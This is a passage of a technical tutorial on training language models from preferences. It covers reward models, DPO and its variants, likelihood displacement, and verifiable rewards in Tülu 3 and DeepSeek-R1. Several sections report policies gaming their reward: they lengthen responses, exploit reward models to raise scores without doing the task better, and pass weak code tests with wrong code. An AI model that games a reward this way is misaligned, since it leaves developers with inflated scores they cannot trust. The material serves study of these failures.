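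A small β magnifies errors in the same way. Suppose a fourth answer, D, repeats its verdict three times at great length. No rater has seen anything like it, so the reward model extrapolates and gives it a 3. If the reference policy writes D 1% of the time and splits the rest equally among the other three answers, the optimal policy writes D 7% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99.99% of the time at β = 0.1. In practice, training usually stops well before the policy reaches the optimum, but the updates push it in that direction.

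### What held-out accuracy leaves out

The natural test of a reward model is how often it picks the response people preferred in pairs it hasn't seen. The InstructGPT reward models scored 72.4% on the labelers whose judgements they had trained on and 69.6% on others. These scores are close to the rate at which the labelers agreed with each other, about 73%. Accuracy improves slowly with more data and larger models. Stiennon and colleagues gained about 1.1 percentage points each time they doubled the data and 1.8 each time they doubled the model's size.

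But a reward model whose accuracy is close to human agreement can still make an important mistake. The fitted scores for A, B and C match 45% of the votes between A and B, 55% of those between A and C, and all of those between B and C. That is 67% overall, the same rate at which two of these raters picked at random would agree. A model that followed the majority on every pair would match 70% of the votes and put A first, whereas the fitted scores put B first. The policy would therefore end up writing a different answer, though the two models differ in accuracy by only about three points.

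Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that this can decide how fast a policy learns. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores over the responses that the policy itself writes for a prompt, which equals half the average squared gap between two such responses:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

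If the policy's usual responses all get nearly the same score, every advantage is close to zero and the updates hardly move the weights. The curvature of the objective shrinks too, so training can't speed up quickly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to gain a given amount of reward is at least proportional to the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum tenfold.

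Multiplying every score by a constant changes the variance, so the paper puts all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Even then, a reward model can have low variance if it separates responses that the policy rarely writes. For example, one that scores A at 1.00, B at 1.01 and C at 0 clearly separates C from the other two, but this is useless to a policy that never produces C. The paper proves that the best reward model therefore depends on the policy. It also proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow to improve a policy, while one that misorders almost every pair can be fast if it scores one good response far above the others. Both proofs assume exact gradients and a simplified policy with a separate adjustable weight for each response.

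Their experiments used ordinary language models, with a policy of 2.8 billion parameters. A strong public reward model stood in for people's true preferences. The researchers trained other reward models on its labels for different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They also made a version of the true reward with smaller gaps between scores but the same rankings.

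| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with squeezed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

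The squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. Over the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward beat training on the true reward. Across the five learned rewards and the squeezed one, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly with the gain, at 0.94. The negative correlation is weak evidence that accuracy hurts, because it rests on only six rewards, one of which was built to be accurate and slow.

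How fast the reward rises isn't all that matters. In longer runs with learned rewards, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In another test with four public reward models, the one with the highest reward variance for every policy produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise with it.

### Reward-model benchmarks

A full training run for each candidate reward model is too expensive for most developers, so they use benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, most of them real user requests that hadn't appeared in earlier tests. In five of its six domains, the reward model has to give its highest score to the one correct response among four, so guessing yields 25%. The sixth has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether the score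 gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the gaps among the right ones. A reward model that fails this test would push a policy towards naming one colour over the others.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, leads the paper's standings with an average of 84.1. It outscores much larger general models prompted to act as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5. It scores lowest, at 66.3, on precise instructions, such as a request to answer without the letter u.

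How useful these scores are depends on how a developer plans to use the reward model. Malik and colleagues first tested best-of-N sampling, in which a policy writes several responses and the reward model selects one. They had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses per prompt, and the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with results on seven other tests. *RM-Bench* (2024), which tests sensitivity to subtle errors and resistance to style, also tracked best-of-N gains in code and maths. These results are expected in theory, because best-of-N uses only the ranking of responses, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

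The results with PPO were different. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against 17 reward models. The policy started at 54.1 on their tests, and a version trained with DPO on the same preferences reached 60.3. The weakest reward models led to worse results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the policy to about the DPO level. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did not improve the policy at all. These had been trained from a different starting model than the policy, in some cases a close relative built on the same base. Results were also worse when a reward model had been trained on a different kind of prompt from those used in PPO. Part of the reason could be that these reward models separate the policy's own responses poorly. The practical advice is to train one's own model with the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead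 of downloading that reward model.

Reward models that score well on benchmarks can still produce worse policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse policies after RLHF. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models with similar benchmark accuracy, both language models that write out their reasoning before they judge. Each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. However, one of the resulting policies kept improving on other tests, while the other's performance collapsed.

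Researchers have tried to find better predictors of policy performance. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that ordinary accuracy penalises all misordered pairs equally, although some errors don't harm policy-gradient training and a few help it. Weighting errors by their harm usually improved the correlation with results after RLHF, but the correlation could still be weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, claims a significantly higher correlation with both best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks. A short training run with the intended policy is still a more direct test.

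### Length and style

Reward models learn whatever features help predict raters' choices, and some of these features have little to do with quality. Length is the best-documented example. Bias toward length is hard to measure because longer answers are often better, so a correlation between length and score proves little by itself.

Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved a summary, then tested whether other people and the reward model preferred the edited version. Over all the edits, the reward model did so nearly as often as people, at 82.8% against 84.1%. The gap was wider for edits that also shortened the summary, at 62.6% against 76.4%. Their policies also learned to write longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered the rate at which people preferred these summaries to the references by about 5 points, to roughly 65% for the larger model, so length explains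 part of the gain from human feedback but not most of it.

The same thing can happen with tone. InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a question had a clear answer. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers suspected this was because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. If labelers rated hedged answers higher, the reward model would have learned to do the same.

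A larger reward model may be less prone to this. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of reasoning models from Nvidia, reports that a policy trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its score largely by writing more, while response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. The larger reward model also led to better results on a chat benchmark that adjusts for style and about 3% higher accuracy on a maths competition.

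The simplest correction is to subtract a fixed amount from the score for each character. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) used 0.001 per character as a baseline, so 500 extra characters lowered the score by half a point. A more flexible correction estimates the typical score at each length and subtracts that. The paper's own method changes the activity of selected neurons inside the reward model and addresses five biases at once. Choosing how many neurons to alter for each bias required searching 16,807 combinations, and the experiments covered two fairly small reward models.

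Corrections like these can appear to work and still fail. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) examined a published calibration that cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across pooled responses to a set of chat prompts. Within individual prompts, the calibration left three of four leading reward models, including the RewardBench 2 leader, with a stronger link to length than before, now in favour of short responses. On school maths problems, all four had a stronger link than before, in favour of long responses. Using the corrected scores to pick responses in best-of-N sampling made the outcome worse in two of the chat tests. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compares the rank correlation between reward and length before and after a correction in four cases. It rose from 0.369 to 0.441 in one case and didn't change significantly in the other three.

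Pooling responses across prompts can give a misleading measure of length bias. Suppose two essay responses to one prompt, of 400 and 500 words, score 3.0 and 2.8, and two factual answers to another, of 20 and 40 words, score 0.2 and 0.1. The shorter response scores higher for each prompt. Across all four, however, longer responses score far higher, because scores for the essay prompt happen to be higher overall, a difference no rater judged. A straight line fitted to the four points rises by about 0.63 per 100 words. Subtracting that trend removes the pooled correlation but widens the shorter essay's lead from 0.2 to about 0.8. Since training and best-of-N both compare responses to the same prompt, a developer should measure length bias within prompts, on responses the policy produces.

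## Training directly on preference pairs

Fitting a reward model and then optimising a policy against it takes two rounds of training, and the policy must keep generating new responses during the second. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective in one round, using stored preference pairs. That objective has a closed-form solution linking each reward to one optimal policy, so Rafailov and colleagues fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a reward model.

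### Deriving the loss

In the closed-form solution, the optimal policy π* multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and divides by Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute Z(x), so this equation is of little use for a single response. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels:

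$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\,\big(d^{*}(y_w)-d^{*}(y_l)\big),\qquad d^{*}(y)=\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The last step is to put this difference into the reward-model loss, with the trainable policy π_θ in place of π*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(d_\theta(y_w)-d_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big)\Big],\qquad d_\theta(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

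The quantity β log(π_θ/π_ref) is the implicit reward, written r̂. It is positive when training has made a response more probable than under the reference policy, and negative when training has made it less probable. DPO's loss is the ordinary reward-model loss with r̂ as the score.

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt determine the reward only up to an additive constant for that prompt. Developers of reward models set this constant by convention. DPO sets it automatically, because its implicit reward is the version of the reward for which Z(x) equals 1. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward has such a version, so the substitution can still represent any set of preferences that Bradley-Terry could describe.

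The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w))\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big)\big]$$

Each update pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down. As in reward model training, the update is weighted by the probability the model assigns to the rejected response being better, so pairs the model ranks in the wrong order get the largest updates. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weight, the model's text could degenerate.

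In the example of the student's email to a professor, suppose the reference policy gives the polite reply a log-probability of −42 and the blunt one −40, which makes the blunt reply about seven times as likely. Before training, the policy and the reference are identical, so both implicit rewards are 0, the loss is 0.69 and the weight is 0.5. If training moves the polite reply's log-probability to −40 and the blunt one's to −45, then with β = 0.1 the implicit rewards are 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for the polite reply and 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5 for the blunt one. The gap is 0.7, which corresponds to a 67% chance of preferring the polite reply. The loss falls to 0.40 and the weight to 0.33.

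The loss has no separate KL penalty. Instead, β sets how far the policy must move to account for a given preference. A predicted preference of 73% for the polite reply over the blunt one requires an implicit-reward gap of 1. To produce it, the odds of the polite reply against the blunt one must rise 2.7-fold at β = 1 and about 22,000-fold at β = 0.1.

This requires only the log-probabilities of stored responses under two models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes DPO's greatest effect as letting many more people experiment with post-training, since it needs less compute and is easier to write from scratch.

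### When DPO and a reward model lead to the same policy

The two routes produce the same policy if they use the same comparisons, β and reference policy, the reward model and policy are flexible enough to represent any function, and every stage reaches a finite, exact optimum. In the job offer example, if raters compare all three answers equally often and the reference policy is uniform, DPO produces the same policies as the reward model did, because it also makes the Bradley-Terry assumption. These policies favor B over A even though most raters prefer A.

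Real policies cannot represent every distribution, and this limit can favor either DPO or training against a separate reward model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs two cases in which the policy depends on only a few features. In one, DPO learns nothing from the comparisons and returns the uniform reference policy, while training against a more flexible reward model produces a strictly better policy from the same restricted class. In the other, the flexible reward model fits the comparisons better than DPO can, but the policy trained against it is worse than DPO's.

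*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) helps explain the mismatch. Near the reference policy, many different rewards lead to the same best policy the model can represent, but DPO's implicit reward can match only one of them. If people's actual reward is a different one, DPO fits the comparisons with the wrong kind of function. The problem disappears when the model has a separate adjustable weight for every response.

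Most preference pairs in real datasets have a single label. Such a pair has no finite best fit, so a fully flexible policy trained on it with DPO would drive the rejected response's probability towards zero, whatever the value of β. A reward model is trained on the same data, but usually for only a few passes, so it gives moderate scores, and the KL penalty then acts against those scores. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports the argument that removing the reward model removes this restraint, so DPO can converge to a policy that always gives the same response. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) shows that the two objectives can have different optima. In the cases its proof covers, widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses slightly beyond its value at the RLHF optimum lowers the DPO loss.

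### Responses that no pair contains

Suppose the developer collects only comparisons of A with B, and A wins 55% of them. DPO's loss is lowest when the implicit-reward gap is log(55/45), or 0.20. With β = 1 and a uniform reference, this means the policy must produce A and B in the ratio 55:45. The loss doesn't depend on how often the policy produces C, so all three of these policies minimize it.

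| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C stays near its starting share | 37% | 30% | 33% |
| C disappears | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| C takes over | 0.55% | 0.45% | 99% |

The policy that training reaches depends on how the network generalises from the responses it is trained on. A reward model also has no data on C, but it still gives C a score, and the KL penalty applies to any response the policy generates. If the reward model scores C halfway between A and B, the optimal policy is the one in the first row.

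Raheja and Pochhi report that, in general, offline methods such as DPO are guaranteed to converge to the best policy only if their data cover the responses of every policy training might consider. Online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of the best policy's responses for the same guarantee. They also describe a hybrid called HyPO, which trains on stored pairs with the DPO loss but adds a KL penalty measured on fresh responses. In the example, even a small penalty would rule out the policy that writes C 99% of the time and keep the probability of C near a third.

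Adding some comparisons with C can still give a poor result. Han and colleagues treat the responses to a prompt as points in a graph and each comparison as a line between two of them. A chain of lines between two responses is enough to place them on one scale only if Bradley-Terry describes the raters. Suppose every rater prefers B to C, but the developer compares only A with B and A with C. If A wins 55% of the time against each, DPO rates B and C as equally good, and at β = 1 the trained model writes each of them 31% of the time.

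A prompt has an almost unlimited number of possible responses but often only one labelled pair, sometimes written by a model other than the one being trained. Rafailov and colleagues recommend starting training from the model that wrote the pairs. If that model is unavailable, they first fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses, so that the pairs are closer to what it would write.

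### Likelihood displacement

DPO can make the preferred response less likely. In the email example, training moved the log-probability of the polite reply from −42 to −40 and that of the other reply from −40 to −45. If they had moved to −46 and −51 instead, the implicit rewards would be −0.4 and −1.1. The gap would still be 0.7, so the loss would still be 0.40. But the polite reply would be about 55 times less likely than before training, and the probability lost by both replies would have gone to responses outside the pair.

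Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They consider it benign if the probability moves to responses as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. To test whether displacement requires long responses or large datasets, they trained models with DPO on a single prompt per run, with one-token answers. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement.

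| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also Maybe, No and Never |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another spelling of "no", but also Yes |

The preferred token's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every setting, taking the largest drop during training and averaging over ten prompts. Training a model to say "No" rather than "Never" could make it say "Yes".

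This happens because of how a language model chooses a token. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding, and has a list of the same length for each token, called the token's unembedding. The inner product of the two lists is the token's logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected one's. If the two tokens are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they have in common, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred token.

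In an invented example, the unembeddings are (1, 0) for No, (1, 1) for Never and (−1, −1) for Yes. The unembedding of No minus that of Never is (0, −1). Moving the hidden embedding one unit in that direction leaves No's logit unchanged, lowers Never's by 1 and raises Yes's by 1. If the probabilities of No, Never and Yes start at 85%, 10% and 5%, moving three units changes them to 46%, 0.3% and 54%. The gap between No and Never has widened, which lowers the loss, but Yes is now the most likely answer.

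For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It sums the hidden embeddings along each response, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared norm of the preferred response's sum. They ranked pairs from a public dataset by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Preferred responses lost more log-probability in groups with higher scores and gained log-probability in groups with low scores. The edit distance between the two responses did not predict displacement.

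Their most worrying result is that safety training meant only to increase refusals made two chat models refuse less often. They had each model write two answers to each unsafe prompt, used a judge model to mark refusals as better, and trained on the pairs with DPO. On more than 70% of prompts both answers were refusals, so the models learned to prefer one refusal over another. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

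They also point out that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, so displacement must be harmless in many cases. It is more likely to do harm in tasks with few acceptable responses. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links displacement to several reports that DPO degrades performance in mathematics and reasoning, where most of the responses that could gain probability are wrong.

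Pushing down the probability of the rejected response has a related effect. If each response has its own logit, a step that makes one response less likely raises the logits of the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely of them gains most. The push stays strong even when the rejected response is already very unlikely. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes this as a squeezing effect, which lowers the probability of everything except the model's most confident response. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows the same pattern in a 410-million-parameter model trained on Anthropic's preference data.

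The simplest remedy is to choose pairs whose responses clearly differ. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, DPO raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Discarding 85% of the pairs wastes a lot of money if people labelled them, but much less if a model did.

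Another remedy adds −log π_θ(y_w|x) to the loss, as in supervised fine-tuning. This breaks the tie in the email example, because a log-probability of −46 for the polite reply now gives a higher loss than −40. In the refusal experiment, the extra term prevented the drop but raised refusals less than filtering did. Researchers have also made the loss push down the rejected response's probability less strongly, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with measures of distance chosen to prevent the effect.

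### What the main variants redefine

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) limits the gap that a preference can produce. Its reward for a response is the probability that a rater prefers it to one drawn from a fixed policy, and *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) points out that this reward is bounded, while DPO's implicit reward can grow until it overwhelms the KL penalty. IPO can also use stored pairs. Let h be the log-ratio of the policy to the reference for the preferred response, minus the same log-ratio for the rejected one. The loss is

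$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}\right]$$

At β = 0.1 the target for h is 5, so increasing the odds of the preferred response beyond about 148 times their starting value raises the loss.

If the fixed policy writes A, B and C equally often, and a draw against an identical answer counts as half a win, the three answers' average chances of winning are 53%, 65% and 32%. These are Borda counts with ties included, so IPO also ranks B first, but it favors B less strongly than DPO does. At β = 0.1, a model trained with IPO writes A 23% of the time, B 74% and C 3%, while one trained with DPO on the same data writes B 99.5% of the time.

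The uniform target strengthens training on nearly tied pairs and weakens it on pairs with an obvious winner, a drawback noted in *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025). *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a perfect fit can also leave a pair in the wrong order. If the reference policy favours the blunt reply by 8 units of log-probability and the target is 5, the blunt reply still leads by 3 at zero loss. IPO does not prevent displacement either, because h can reach its target while both responses become less likely. Razin and colleagues observed this in their IPO experiments.

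Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs no pairs. Each training example is one response marked good or bad, like a thumbs-up from a user. KTO borrows from prospect theory, the economic theory in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Here the outcome is the log-ratio of the response, log(π_θ/π_ref), and the reference point z₀ is an estimate of the policy's current KL divergence from the reference policy. With weights λ for the two kinds of label, the losses are

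$$\lambda_{\text{good}}\Big[1-\sigma\Big(\beta\big(\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}-z_0\big)\Big)\Big]\quad\text{and}\quad\lambda_{\text{bad}}\Big[1-\sigma\Big(\beta\big(z_0-\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big)\Big)\Big]$$

The curve flattens at both ends, so a few mistaken labels on extreme responses have little influence. Developers can also adjust the separate weights to compensate when one label is far more common than the other, which *MR-Align* (2025) describes as one of the method's strengths.

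*KTO* (2024) describes the method as maximising the utility of responses instead of the likelihood of preferences. The job-offer example shows how this can help. Comparisons could not distinguish the flexible majority, which likes B almost as much as A, from the committed majority, which gets little from B. Suppose people mark an answer good if its utility in the earlier table is at least 0.5. With the flexible majority, A gets 55% approval, B 100% and C 45%. With the committed majority, A gets 55% and B 45%. C gets none, because the minority in that population values it at 0.4 instead of 0.6. In both populations, the most approved answer has the highest average utility.

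That result depends on people's threshold for calling a response good. With equal weights, KTO pushes up any response that more than half of raters approve and pushes down the rest, with a strength proportional to the distance from half. At the same log-ratio, the push on B, with 100% approval, is therefore ten times as strong as the push on A, with 55%.

Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) drops the reference policy. Its score is the response's average log-probability per token, multiplied by β, and the preferred response must lead by a margin γ:

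$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(m(y_w)-m(y_l)\big)-\gamma\Big)\Big],\qquad m(y)=\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y|x)}{|y|}$$

where |y| is the number of tokens. Suppose the polite reply, at −42, has 30 tokens and the blunt one, at −40, has 20. The averages are −1.4 and −2.0, so SimPO scores the polite reply higher before any training. DPO would score them equally, because neither has moved from the reference.

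*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains that SimPO drops the reference model because DPO's ranking of two responses often differs from their ranking by the likelihood the model uses to generate text. SimPO trains directly on that likelihood, adjusted for length. Dropping the reference model also saves memory, but the loss no longer ties the policy to its starting point, so the margin, small learning rates and short training have to limit how far the policy moves.

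Other variants keep DPO's score but use more than two responses at once. Developers often sample many responses to a prompt, score them all, and keep only one pair. *GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the responses into a good group and a bad group and compares several ways of contrasting them. The most direct, All-Pairs, averages the DPO loss over every combination of a good and a bad response, so eight of each give 64 pairs. Its gradient is the same on average as that of DPO on one randomly chosen pair, but less noisy.

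Some of the alternative losses change the emphasis. The Softmax loss concentrates on the bad responses that currently have the highest implicit rewards. The Margin loss compares only the two groups' averages, so one excellent response can make up for a poor one in the same group. All of these losses discard the original scores after splitting the responses into good and bad groups, so the best and worst responses in the good group count as equally good.

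Comparing many responses together normally requires a lot of memory. Leng and colleagues avoid this by computing a signed weight for each response, much like an advantage in GRPO, and then updating on the responses one at a time. Larger groups helped up to about eight responses, after which the gains flattened. The supervised term was important here too, because without it the implicit reward of good responses fell substantially and several runs collapsed.

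### Online DPO

DPO can also train on pairs generated during training. In online DPO, the current policy writes two or more responses to a prompt, a labeller picks a better and a worse one, the policy takes a DPO step on that pair, and the cycle repeats. Some developers generate pairs in large batches and run DPO on each batch in turn. The reference policy can stay frozen throughout. People are usually too slow and expensive to label at this pace, so the labeller is a reward model, an automatic checker or a language model acting as judge.

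This solves much of the coverage problem. If the policy starts to write C more often, C appears in more pairs and the labeller can mark it down. But fresh pairs don't solve displacement, and may make it worse, because two responses from one model tend to be similar. The refusal experiment used fresh pairs from the model under training.

Training online can also change which answer counts as better, even with the same raters. Suppose a randomly chosen rater labels each pair of answers about the job offer, with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference. At first the policy writes A, B and C equally often, and B gains most because it always beats C. But as C becomes rare, most of the informative pairs compare A with B, and A wins 55% of those. The updates cancel out on average when the policy writes A 86% of the time, B 13% and C less than 1%. A policy trained with DPO on a stored set with equal numbers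 of each pair would write B 99.5% of the time.

Online training here moves the result from the Borda winner towards the majority winner, because responses are now compared with the policy's own responses. This is similar to self-play in Nash learning. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that an online version of IPO is equivalent to Nash-MD, the algorithm from Munos and colleagues.

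A different labeller would give a different result. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of each pair scores B above A. If it labels the pairs by picking the higher score, B always wins, and training moves the policy towards writing only B at any value of β. If the developer instead samples each label with the probability the reward model predicts, the optimum is again the KL-penalised policy for those scores. Both methods need a reward model, which DPO was supposed to make unnecessary, and the policy can learn the reward model's biases, including any preference for length.

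When a checker labels the responses, "better" means passing the check. In online experiments on maths problems, Leng and colleagues sorted the policy's responses by whether the final answer was correct, so a prompt yields no pairs if its responses are all correct or all wrong.

*Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) has the judge give each of the policy's new responses a numerical score instead of choosing between two, then fine-tunes the policy on those responses with weights based on the scores. In the paper's tests, the judge's scores agreed with people more often than its pairwise choices did.

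## Writing the reward as a rule or an automatic check

For some tasks, a short program can score responses by comparing a maths answer with a reference or running tests on code. The developer then needs no raters or preference pairs, and the program can score every new response the policy generates. "Better" means passing the program's check, which is close to, but not the same as, being correct.

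### From a response to a 1 or a 0

A program that checks a maths answer must first find it. The prompt usually tells the model to put its final answer in a box. The program extracts the contents, strips out formatting, and compares what remains with the reference answer, as text and perhaps also as a number or an algebraic expression. A failure at any of these steps can make the program reject a correct answer. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) found that looking for the answer in three places instead of one sometimes raised a model's reported score on competition problems by up to 10 points.

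Suppose a problem asks how many four-digit PINs exist, and the reference answer is 10,000. One response reasons correctly and ends with "10000.", with a full stop. Another mistakenly counts every number from 0 to 10,000 and answers 10,001. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four widely used checkers and found that a full stop alone can make a checker reject an answer it would otherwise accept. One checker also accepts 10,001 because it tolerates a relative error of 0.01%, though it rejects 101 when the answer is 100. Depending on the checker, the correct response could get a reward of 0 (a false negative) or the wrong one could get a reward of 1 (a false positive). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives a real case: an exact-match check rejected 0.028672 because the reference was 448/15625, the same number written as a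 fraction.

To check code, a program runs the submission on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the required ones. Suppose the task is to return the numbers that appear more than once in a list, and there are three tests. The first submission below compares each number only with the next one. The second compares each number with all the others, but scans the list from the end.

| Input | Required output | Neighbours only | Scan from the end |
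|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 2, 3] | [2] | [2] | [2] |
| [4, 4, 5, 5] | [4, 5] | [4, 5] | [5, 4] |
| [1, 2, 3] | [ ] | [ ] | [ ] |
| **Reward** | | **1** | **0** |

The first submission is wrong because it finds no repeats in [2, 1, 2], but it passes because no test puts another number between the repeated ones. The second is correct, since the task never specified an order. Adding a test such as [2, 1, 2] would catch the first error, and ignoring order when comparing outputs would stop the check from rejecting the second submission.

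Formal proofs leave less room for this. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step, so a flawed argument should fail. But someone has to translate the problem into Lean, and a proof of a mistranslated statement still earns the full reward. Xin cites an audit that produced 4,833 findings across five Lean benchmarks.

Format constraints are the easiest to check because a program can count words or look for a forbidden letter. Such a program doesn't test anything else about the response, so an empty response passes a check for a maximum of 100 words.

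### Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1

Researchers had already used answer checks to train models on maths alone. Lambert and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI, named the approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and made it the last stage of a general post-training recipe, after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They kept the usual KL-penalised objective but replaced the reward model with a check that returns 10 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. Their 8-billion-parameter model used a KL coefficient of β = 0.05. This is a very weak penalty, equivalent to β = 0.005 with a reward of 1 for a correct response.

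The training used PPO and about 30,000 prompts, half maths problems and half instructions with a checkable constraint. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on school maths, from 42.0% to 43.7% on competition maths, and from 81.1% to 82.4% on following precise instructions. Its average across all tests rose only from 64.4 to 64.8, and its safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. Some runs did better on the trained skills and worse on the rest, and average scores usually fell as the policy moved further from the reference. Adding a reward model's score to the check made the results noisier.

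*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) relied on checks much more heavily. The researchers trained a model called R1-Zero from a pre-trained base model, without supervised fine-tuning. Its reward was the sum of an accuracy reward, from answer matching or test cases, and a format reward for putting the reasoning inside designated tags. R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The researchers used a KL penalty but replaced the reference policy with the current one every 400 steps, so the penalty didn't limit how far the policy could move over the whole run.

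DeepSeek trained its earlier maths model against a reward model, but avoided neural reward models for R1-Zero's reasoning. It had seen policies exploit such reward models in large-scale training, raising the score without doing the task better. Retraining the reward model to keep up with the policy would also have taken a lot of computation and complicated the pipeline.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, which neither reward discouraged. For the released model, R1, the researchers first fine-tuned on examples of readable reasoning. They then added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. This reward slightly lowered performance, but they kept it because people preferred the result.

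R1 also needed learned rewards, since no program can check whether advice is helpful. The researchers had DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, compare each pair of responses four times in random order. They kept 66,000 pairs with a clear difference, balanced so that preferred and rejected responses had comparable lengths overall, and trained a helpfulness reward model on them. This model scored only the final answer, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. A separate safety model, trained on responses to 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe, scored both the reasoning and the final answer.

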